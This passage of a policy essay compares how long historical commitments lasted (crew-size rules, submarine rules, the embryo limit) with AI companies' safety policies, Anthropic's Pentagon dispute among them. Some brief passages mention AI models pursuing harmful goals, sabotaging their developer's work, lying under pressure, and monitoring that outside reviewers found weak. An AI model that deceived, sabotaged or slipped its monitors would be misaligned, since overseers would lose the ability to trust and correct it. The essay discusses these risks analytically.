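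Bleaney and Tian's main finding was that currency pegs had become more durable. Among pegged currencies that did not switch to floating, 10.9% a year changed their rate in 1980–99, compared with 4.5% a year in 2000–16. If the yearly risk stayed at 10.9%, a peg would have about a 10% chance of going 20 years without a change. At 4.5%, the chance would be about 40%. Even a 1% yearly risk leaves only a 37% chance of lasting a century, so a permanent promise needs a yearly risk very close to zero.

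Governments appear to have kept their exchange-rate promises more often mainly because inflation fell, which gave them less reason to break them. When prices rise faster at home than abroad, a country's exports become too expensive and devaluing becomes more attractive. In Bleaney and Tian's estimates, each extra percentage point of inflation, up to about 20%, raised the chance of a change the next year by 0.4 percentage points. AI differs from this case because the gain from breaking a limit is growing.

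### National constitutions

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, traced 792 national constitutions from 1789 to 2006. Countries had replaced 518 and suspended 82, leaving 192 in force. The average constitution lasted 17 years. Half had ended by age 18, and only 19% were expected to last 50 years. A coup roughly doubled the risk of replacement, and defeat in war raised it by about half.

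Elkins and colleagues estimated that a constitution with a relatively easy amendment procedure had a 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for one with a relatively difficult procedure. They reasoned that a president who feels constrained by a rigid constitution may discard it entirely. Hugo Chávez did this in Venezuela in 1999, when opponents in the legislature stood in the way of an amendment.

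Elkins and colleagues measured how long constitutions survived, not how long each rule in them did, so their finding doesn't show that flexible limits on AI would last. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia secured amendments that let them run for re-election, while the constitutions themselves stayed in force. A company could similarly keep an AI safety policy for decades by amending it whenever a limit became expensive.

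Mexico is a more encouraging example. Its 1917 constitution barred presidents from re-election, and no president has since served a second term. Congress loosened the ban in the 1920s for a former president, Álvaro Obregón, but an assassin killed him before he could take office again, and Congress later restored the ban. Elkins and colleagues attribute the limit's survival largely to the public's respect for the constitution.

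### The airline flight engineer

Cockpits once had a third crew member, the flight engineer, who monitored the engines, fuel and electrical systems. From 1948, American regulators required one on four-engine airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds. In 1965 they replaced the weight threshold with a case-by-case judgment about workload, under which a manufacturer had to show that its proposed crew was large enough to fly safely. Manufacturers were soon selling jets designed for two pilots.

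The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union, kept a third crew member in some cockpits for longer. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* says the first Boeing 737s flew with three people partly because of union policy, even though regulators had certified the aircraft for two. When regulators approved the larger DC-9-80 for two pilots in August 1980, the union objected and threatened a walkout. An agreement to appoint a presidential task force averted the walkout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*.

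The union argued that a third person provided a margin of safety when work suddenly piled up, and could also watch for other aircraft and help if a pilot fell ill. Airlines and manufacturers replied that automation had taken over most of the engineer's work, and that a bored third person might distract the pilots. Each side had money at stake, in wages or in jobs, and each had studies that supported it. In 1969, United Air Lines and the union had found that the third crew member on a 737 was significantly better than either pilot at noticing traffic and missed procedures. Boeing found that jets with two-person crews had the better accident record, but a critic at Western Airlines objected that Boeing had left out accidents in a way that favored those jets.

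For the *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) reviewed these studies, held ten days of public hearings and rode in the cockpits of both kinds of aircraft. They noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to. They concluded that aircraft with two-person crews had at least as good a safety record as those with three, and that safety would not justify adding a third person on the DC-9-80 or the new Boeing and Airbus jets. They also recommended better workload tests and fewer distractions for crews of any size.

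The evidence for two-person crews was good but not decisive. American scheduled airlines had no fatal passenger accidents in more than four million flights in 1980, but some of those flights had three-person crews. Two-person crews flew 42% of passenger departures that year, so the union was trying to stop a practice that airlines already relied on. Even the union conceded that a third person might one day become unnecessary.

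Airlines phased out flight engineers over the following decades, and flying became much safer. Between February 2009 and January 2025, American airlines had no major fatal crash. Collision-warning systems, more reliable engines and better training account for much of the improvement, so the record cannot show that removing the engineer improved safety. But the danger the union feared did not materialize on any large scale. Few revisions in history come closer to being justified, since the reason for the rule had faded and the decision followed an open inquiry.

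### One pilot during cruise

Long flights carry extra pilots so that some can rest. Manufacturers, including Airbus, have explored letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps, which would let airlines carry fewer pilots. Pilots' unions have opposed the idea. A white paper from Cleared to Dream, a site run by the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), estimates that 99.9994% of malfunctions in which pilots intervene do not end in an accident. But airliners already carry at least two pilots, so the figure doesn't measure how often a pilot flying alone would have avoided an accident.

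Direct tests are more informative. Werfelman (2018) describes NASA research that compared several crew configurations, including a single pilot. The researchers concluded that human pilots were critical to recovering from abnormal situations, even when flying alone. This finding supports keeping a human pilot in the cockpit more clearly than it supports keeping two pilots.

In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded from its own research that nobody could yet show that, in today's cockpits, having one pilot fly the cruise while the other rests is as safe as flying with two. The problems included the lone pilot falling ill or asleep, the resting pilot being groggy when woken in an emergency, and having no second person to catch mistakes. The agency turned to studying smarter cockpits. The two-pilot rule has therefore held, but for a reason that better technology could remove.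 There is no accident record to compare because large airlines have not adopted single-pilot cruise.

The rule has also survived partly because, unlike a limit on AI autonomy, it does not stop airlines from automating the work. On a typical flight, the autopilot does most of the flying while both pilots monitor it.

### Two-person train crews

American freight train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two by the 1990s, an engineer who drives and a conductor who manages the train and deals with problems. No federal regulation specifically set a minimum crew size until 2024. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit recounts this history in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026).

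Pressure to require two-person train crews grew after an oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013 and killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed the requirement in 2016 but withdrew it in 2019, saying its accident data did not establish that one-person crews were less safe. It also tried to block states from setting their own minimums. A federal appeals court threw out the withdrawal in 2021, partly because the agency had not addressed the safety concerns people had raised. The FRA proposed a two-person minimum again in 2022 and received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5% of them in favor.

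The 2024 rule requires two people on most trains but has several exceptions:

- Small and medium-sized railroads that had run one-person trains for at least two years may continue, even with hazardous cargo, if they notify the FRA and meet certain safety conditions.
- They may also start new one-person operations by giving notice, provided the trains carry no hazardous materials.
- The largest railroads, and any railroad that wants to start carrying hazardous materials with one person, need the FRA's approval. They must show that the operation will be at least as safe as it would be with two people.

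The FRA had originally proposed a complete ban on one-person crews for hazardous cargo, so it loosened the rule before adopting it.

Railroads sued, partly over the labor costs. On 11 August 2026 the appeals court upheld the rule by two votes to one. The rule's exceptions helped it in court. The judges gave less weight to the predicted costs partly because the FRA might approve one-person crews, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. The rule also survived a change of government. BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, credited the Trump administration with defending a regulation that the Biden administration had issued.

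Opponents still dispute that the rule makes trains safer. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* argues that one-person crews have operated safely and that no substantial data show a need for two. The best-known accidents do not settle the dispute. At Lac-Mégantic, the engineer had parked the train for the night and left before it rolled away. Reuters cites the 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, as part of the background to the rule, but that train had three people on board. Two years is too short to judge the rule's effect on accidents.

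Small railroads that use one-person crews must eventually fit their locomotives with an "alerter". If the engineer does nothing for too long, the device sounds an alarm and then stops the train. Nominal compliance can satisfy this check, because the alerter detects whether the engineer is awake and moving the controls, but not whether the engineer is paying attention.

### Submarines and merchant ships

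Germany's submarines sank merchant ships without warning in the First World War, which helped bring the United States into the war in 1917. The naval powers responded in the London Naval Treaty of 1930 by barring submarines from sinking a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only if land or another ship was near enough. The powers reaffirmed the rule in a separate protocol in 1936, which Germany accepted that year.

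To obey the rule, a submarine captain had to surface, which gave up the vessel's main advantage, exposed its thin hull to gunfire, and gave the merchant ship time to radio for help. A submarine also had no room for another ship's crew. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning, against its orders. Over the following year Germany removed its remaining restrictions in the waters around Britain.

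The United States abandoned the rule within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, when the chief of naval operations ordered the fleet to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". American submarines sank more than a thousand Japanese merchant ships, crippling an economy that depended on imports. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the protocol, but it did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because Britain and the United States had fought similarly. The protocol was never repealed.

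### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s, several countries were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers at a distance, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. In October 1995, states adopted a protocol that bans laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and bars governments from transferring them to anyone. The Red Cross had campaigned for the ban, arguing that deliberately blinding people was needlessly cruel. The United States had resisted a ban until shortly before states agreed to the protocol.

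No battlefield use of a blinding laser weapon has been confirmed since the ban. Armies may still use lasers to aim, to dazzle people temporarily and to disable optical equipment, even if these uses accidentally blind someone. They gave up little by accepting the ban, because they can usually shoot a soldier who is close enough to blind. The wording leaves room for redefinition, since a dazzling laser may blind at short range and whether the ban applies depends on what the laser's designers intended.

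### The 14-day limit on embryo research

An American ethics board proposed in 1979 that scientists should not grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. A British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984, and Britain made it law in 1990. Around day 14, a structure called the primitive streak appears, after which an embryo can normally no longer split into twins. Some people saw this point as the beginning of an individual. Warnock also wanted a limit that anyone could check by counting days.

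For decades, the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab did not restrict research in practice, because scientists could not keep an embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. In 2016, two teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Researchers now had a reason to want more time, since studying the third and fourth weeks of development could help explain miscarriages and birth defects.

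In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed growing human embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research. The society called for public discussion and said that a specialized review could consider individual projects where the research had broad support and was legal. British law kept the 14-day limit, but in 2024 the country's fertility regulator recommended extending it to 28 days.

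The new reasons for research were real, and the society changed its position openly, but no one had refuted the original moral argument. The embryo still reached the same stage at the same age, though research beyond that stage had become more valuable.

### Four explanations for why some rules last

These cases are a small and biased sample. People remember the submarine rules because they failed so completely, and the laser ban because it is a rare success. Historians have less reason to write about rules that nobody wanted to break. The cases also ended in different ways. Flight engineers disappeared largely because the danger they guarded against had passed, so their case should not count as a broken promise.

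| Rule | Gain from dropping it | Clear line? | Breach easy to see? | In place before anyone relied on the practice? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight engineer | One crew member's pay | Until 1965 | Yes | Not by 1980 | Ended after open review |
| Two pilots during cruise | Fewer pilots on long flights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Still holds |
| Two-person train crew | One crew member's pay | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | Mostly | Upheld in 2026 |
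| Submarine rules | Very large in wartime | Mostly | Yes | No | Collapsed in war |
| Blinding-laser ban | Small | Depends on intent | Use, but not design | Yes | Still holds |
| 14-day embryo limit | None at first, then growing | Yes | Mostly through publications | Yes | Guidelines loosened in 2021 |

Low military or commercial value best explains why some rules lasted. The laser ban held because armies gave up little, while navies would have had to give up a great deal to follow the submarine rules, which failed. The embryo limit came under pressure once breaking it became useful, and currency pegs lasted longer when inflation fell. The two-pilot and train-crew rules are exceptions, since companies could save money on many trips by using smaller crews. But these rules bind every competitor, so obeying them puts no company at a disadvantage.

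A clear line does much less to protect a rule. A currency peg is a single number, yet nearly half of pegs lasted only a year. The laser ban has held even though it depends on a designer's intentions. Clarity may still help a little. EU governments met the familiar limits on deficits and debt more often than the complicated spending rules, although economic growth also made the limits easier to meet.

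Making violations easy to detect helps only if someone is willing to act on them. Everyone could see the German and French deficits in 2003, and neither side in the submarine war hid its campaign. Crew rules are easier to enforce because a regulator can count the people on board, and workers whose jobs depend on the rule have a reason to report violations. Doctors who review insurance claims might also report an insurer that stopped using them, but they would have less reason to report that they were approving claims without reading them.

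Adopting a rule before anyone depends on the forbidden practice seems to help. Regulators found it easier to refuse single-pilot cruise, which no large airline had adopted, than the FRA did to ban one-person trains that were already running. But people tend to adopt rules early when the forbidden practice is not yet worth much, so it is difficult to tell whether the timing or the low value helps. The embryo limit comes closest to separating the two, because it was in place decades before anyone could break it. The guidelines loosened within five years of scientists getting close, so early adoption seems to have delayed the pressure without preventing it.

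The crew rules suggest that whether a limit lasts also depends on who has to prove their case. In 2019 the FRA dropped its proposal because the data did not show that one-person crews were more dangerous. Under the 2024 rule, a large railroad has to show that one-person crews are at least as safe. European regulators kept two pilots because nobody could demonstrate that one was enough. When there is little evidence, putting the burden of proof on those who want to automate can preserve a limit for years, but only until they can meet that burden.

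## Company records of promises made and changed

Regulators enforce the crew rules on railroads and airlines, but AI companies have written most of their own safety rules and can rewrite them. The companies often publish both the old and new versions, so outsiders can date each change and compare it with the company's stated reasons.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting model weights from theft, labeling AI-generated content and reporting what the models could and could not do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on the evidence they had published by the end of 2024.

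The commitments were too vague to score directly, so Wang and colleagues took 30 phrases from them and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One was whether the company had a program to detect threats from its own staff. A company scored 1 if its own public documents showed that it did, and 0 otherwise. Leaks and press reports did not count.

The 16 companies averaged 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13%. They averaged only 17% on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero.

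A company may score zero because it did nothing, or only because it published nothing. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and a company that explains how it guards its model weights may help thieves. Some of the companies also do little model development, so they had few weights to guard. A score of 1 can overstate what a company did, because a document may describe a practice that staff do not follow. The scores also do not show whether a company changed its behavior because of the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to keep such promises, for example six months after making them.

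None of the 30 questions covers human approval of an AI system's actions, so the study is evidence about voluntary promises in general. Its main lesson for limits on autonomy is that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its promise.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a policy for managing catastrophic risks from its future models. It has since revised this policy, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, eight times. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. More dangerous models needed stronger safeguards. If those safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would pause training or delay release until they were.

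Suppose tests showed that a half-trained model was close to being able to help terrorists cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic had not yet secured the model's weights against criminal hackers. Under the policy, Anthropic would stop training until it had secured them.

Anthropic expected that a pause might be costly and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford one. It also said that when judging how much danger its model added, it would not discount harms that competitors' models already made possible, because a rival's dangerous model did not make Anthropic's acceptable.

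The policy had one escape clause, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help with the defense. Anthropic would have to consult governments first and explain its reasons publicly as far as it could.

This was still a public pledge, despite its detail. Anthropic's board could amend it after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but did not need the Trust's consent. The company promised to publish changes before they took effect and expected most to be incremental.

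### Small breaches and a wider exit

A year later, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported several lapses. It finished one round of safety tests three days after the three-month deadline. In one area, it had not designed the tests to provide the safety margin the policy described. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible. Without the report, outsiders would probably never have noticed them.

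Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, extended the testing interval to six months and removed the fixed safety margin. Anthropic said that frequent deadlines led to rushed tests and that the science could not yet support a precise margin. Both reasons may be good, but the new terms would have allowed what Anthropic had reported as breaches that autumn.

Version 2.0 also made it easier to loosen the policy because of competition. A careless competitor could now justify doing so, where previously it had taken something like a rogue state. The relevant clause, which remained in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), applied if another developer without equivalent safeguards passed a danger threshold, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, on the reasoning that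 this would add little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Version 2.2 made a smaller change on 14 May 2025, excluding theft by sophisticated insiders from a security standard that Anthropic was about to apply for the first time. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not change the risk much. It activated the standard later that month. Even if its argument was right, Anthropic met a standard that it had just made easier by redefining it.

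### Dropping the pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic repealed the promise to pause. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company described a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons but moved the protection of model weights from hostile states to the industry recommendations.

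Anthropic's announcement (2026) gave further reasons. Models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that it was high. American politics had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. The research organization RAND had described the strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

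Anthropic also considered defining its future safety levels so that it could easily meet them, but decided that this would undermine the policy's spirit and chose open repeal instead.

The old policy may also have discouraged candor. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that declaring a dangerous capability could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic therefore had a reason to conclude that its models did not yet have such a capability.

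When Anthropic dropped the promise, it wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. In Strotz's terms, Anthropic chose a plan it expected to follow instead of binding itself in advance.

Critics objected that Anthropic had let people believe it was bound. One said that employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. Defenders replied that a first attempt at a new kind of policy was always likely to change a lot. The 2023 text gives some support to each side. It set out a procedure for amendments, but removing the pause commitment was more than an incremental change.

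Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, first reacted negatively to the change because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models that posed unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favorably, partly because they had never thought the company was likely to pause. They preferred that Anthropic be honest about what it would do rather than make a promise it would not keep. They also welcomed its new Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which cover some models that only its own staff can use. They still worried that other companies would weaken their policies without disclosing more in return, and that Anthropic would largely be evaluating its own work.

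Whether this change was a justified revision or an erosion of the promise depends on what a pause by one company would have achieved. If pausing would only have let more careless rivals take the lead, the promise no longer served its purpose. But Anthropic had not tested this forecast by pausing, and the dangers that prompted the promise remained. Anthropic made the change openly, but the evidence it gave seems to fit erosion under expected competition better than justified revision.

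Outsiders had little legal power over the decision. Anthropic addresses California's SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so it can weaken its Responsible Scaling Policy without changing the framework that the state enforces.

### Moving the threshold for automated research

Anthropic's policy has long treated AI that can do AI research as a special danger because it could speed up every other danger. Anthropic changed what counts as having that capability between versions 2.2 and 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

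| Version | Effective | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Lower threshold: AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Upper threshold: AI progress speeds up so much that one year brings two years of average 2018–24 progress |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–24 progress into one |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further |

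Suppose a model can do everything that Anthropic's entry-level researchers do but cannot replace its senior scientists. Under version 2.2, the model would have crossed the lower threshold, and Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own to an acceptable level. Under version 3.4, that ability alone would not cross the threshold.

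On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. The timing suggests that the threshold was about to become inconvenient. But crossing it would not have seriously harmed Anthropic, because it already had the required security standard in place and had begun publishing reports on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work.

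Version 3.4 also clarified what counts as acceleration. Suppose a shortage of chips would have cut AI progress to a third of its normal speed, but AI researchers brought it back to normal. They would have tripled the pace relative to what it would otherwise have been, but version 3.4 would not count this as a doubling, because overall progress was no faster than before. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement.

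Some changes did not clearly loosen the policy. The upper threshold in version 2.2 corresponded to roughly a thousandfold yearly gain in effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more chips. An illustration in version 3.4 equates a doubled rate of progress with only an 81-fold gain, because it is based on slower normal progress. Anthropic published a log explaining its changes, which makes these redefinitions much easier to notice than most. Its policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, listed version 3.4 as the newest.

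### Promises that depend on competitors

In place of the pause, Anthropic adopted three competitor-contingent commitments, in Appendix A of the policy:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
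- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

These commitments leave a gap when even one rival lacks strong safeguards. Suppose Anthropic is not in the lead and four rivals have highly capable models, but only three can show that theirs are safe. Nothing in the appendix would then require Anthropic to delay.

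Anthropic's duty to match careful rivals begins only when there is strong evidence that they are careful, so a secretive rival has the same effect as a careless one. The insurers in the repeated game, by contrast, cooperated until they learned of a breach. Two companies with identical policies and excellent safeguards could both go ahead without waiting because neither had shown the other what it was doing. Anthropic acknowledged that it would often not know enough to tell whether a commitment applied, and hoped that companies would publish evidence of their safety work.

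Under the appendix, a model counts as "highly capable" only once it crosses the threshold for automated research. Each time Anthropic redefines that threshold, it also moves the point at which it might have to delay.

Anthropic's board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that rivals already pose. But the board can amend that requirement after consulting the trust, just as it could amend the promise to pause.

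Anthropic can pause when the policy does not require it, and it did so in November 2026, when it stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for AI legislation alongside voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken.

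Anthropic's pause in general release is evidence that a company can hold back without a binding promise. It is weaker evidence that a promise would last. Outsiders could not have relied on the pause beforehand, and Anthropic can resume releases when it chooses unless something else binds it. Pausing general release also does not by itself stop a company from training more powerful models or using them in-house.

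### Google, OpenAI and xAI

In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. Google removed the list in February 2025. Two executives wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promised appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law.

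Google repealed the policy after less than seven years. It justified the change with a different view of who would build military AI if companies like Google did not, and did not argue that AI weapons had become harmless. The justification may be sound, but it arose from competition.

OpenAI's usage policy once banned both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". In January 2024 the company deleted the second phrase but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said the rewrite made the policy clearer and that some national security work, such as cybersecurity, fitted its mission. The new policy no longer explicitly banned other military uses, such as planning an army's supply routes. This repealed part of the original ban, though readers who relied on OpenAI's description might have thought only the wording had changed.

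In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause made a requirement that had appeared unconditional depend on what competitors do.

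Elon Musk's AI company xAI differs because its promise was weak from the start. Its risk management framework of August 2025 required released models to lie less than half the time on a test that pressures them to contradict what they appear to believe. A company has little reason to repeal or redefine a limit this loose. xAI did miss its deadline for the framework, since it had said in February that it would publish the final version within three months.

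### Outside checks

In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building a system that could find weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic kept a promise on a hard technical problem, but it judged the result itself and also chose the goal, and a company can choose goals it expects to reach.

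Outside reviewers can see more than the public can. In October 2026 the research group METR published its review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

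Wang and colleagues had to base the White House scores on what companies chose to publish. METR had more access to the one company it reviewed and was less impressed. One report on one company does not show that private evidence always looks worse.

The US government has since arranged for audits of several companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies, whose commitments are voluntary, like those of 2023. In December Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

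The 2023 commitments included no way to monitor whether companies kept them, so auditors would be a clear improvement. An auditor could check, for example, whether a company restricts access to its model weights. But a company that hires its own auditor may choose a lenient one, and an audit can only compare the company's conduct with the rules in force at the time, so it can't cover a limit the company has already repealed.

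### Which of these promises limit autonomy

Most of these promises restrict which AI systems companies may develop or release, or what customers may use them for, and almost none limit AI autonomy.

| Promise | What it limits | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Mostly how companies test, secure and report on models | Kept unevenly, as far as public documents show |
| Anthropic's pause | Development and release | Repealed, 2026 |
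| Anthropic's testing schedule | Development | Small breaches, then redefined, 2024 |
| Anthropic's threshold for automated research | Development and release | Redefined, 2026 |
| Google's weapons pledge | Use | Repealed, 2025 |
| OpenAI's military ban | Use | Partly repealed, 2024 |
| OpenAI's safeguard requirements | Development and release | Redefined to depend on rivals, 2025 |
| xAI's honesty threshold | Release | Published late, with a loose limit |

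Anthropic's policy treats autonomy as something that makes a model dangerous. The 2023 version required stronger safeguards once a model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Version 2.0 turned that threshold into a checkpoint that called for more testing and faster preparation. Neither version required a person to approve any particular action. Google's pledge was broader than a limit on autonomy because it ruled out weapons even if a soldier approved every shot.

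These records may therefore be too pessimistic a guide to limits on autonomy, which usually burden a company less than a pause would. However, the rewritten policies were public, so outsiders could see what had changed. If a company let human approval become a formality, there would be no old and new versions to compare.

The rules that AI companies set for their customers come closest to a limit on autonomy. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy required a qualified professional to review Claude's output before it became final in certain high-risk uses, including decisions about insurance claims. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced clearer requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as health and finance, and new controls for cases where Claude takes physical actions autonomously. The new rules took effect on 12 November 2026, too recently to have much of a record. They bind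 customers, who may break them without being detected, and Anthropic updates the policy every year.

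## Case study of Anthropic's refusal to permit fully autonomous weapons

The US military asked Anthropic to drop two of its rules for customers, which was the hardest test those rules had faced. Anthropic refused, was punished, and then sued. The lawsuits revealed private emails, meetings and memos, many of which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described in its August 2026 ruling. Few other disputes over a limit on AI autonomy are as well documented.

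### From a contract to an ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon later used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, under looser rules than those for Anthropic's commercial customers. By January 2026 those looser rules allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

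For two years the Pentagon did not treat these prohibitions as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on another Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. From December to early March, Amodei traded draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree.

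On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, met Anthropic's leaders. He called their concerns "understandable" but gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If they refused, he threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. He also warned he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

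Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Lawfare, a site that covers national security law, found only one earlier publicly reported use of either law.

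On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. They did not reach one, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude from their systems.

### Who should decide

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should set the limits on military AI, and that a supplier should not add its own. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that the military needs full access to any model it builds into sensitive systems, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. A commander who relies on Claude in battle has good reason to want to know in advance that it will do what the law allows.

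The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the limits would have barely restricted it at the time. But unlike a statement of intent, a contract would have bound the Pentagon even if its plans changed, so both sides had reason to fight over a use that neither expected soon.

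The Pentagon worried that Anthropic's demands would change too. Its lawyer told an appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. He argued that Anthropic had trained and tested Claude, knew how it tended to fail, and did not believe it was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be so grave. This resembles a manufacturer refusing to sell a part for a use it considers unsafe.

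The Pentagon and outside cloud providers could also judge Claude's reliability, because they tested each model before the military used it. If the Pentagon's tests had shown that Claude was ready and Anthropic had disagreed, Anthropic's terms would still have prevailed. The Pentagon's objection to that arrangement did not depend on whether Anthropic was right about the technology.

### A limit tied to present reliability

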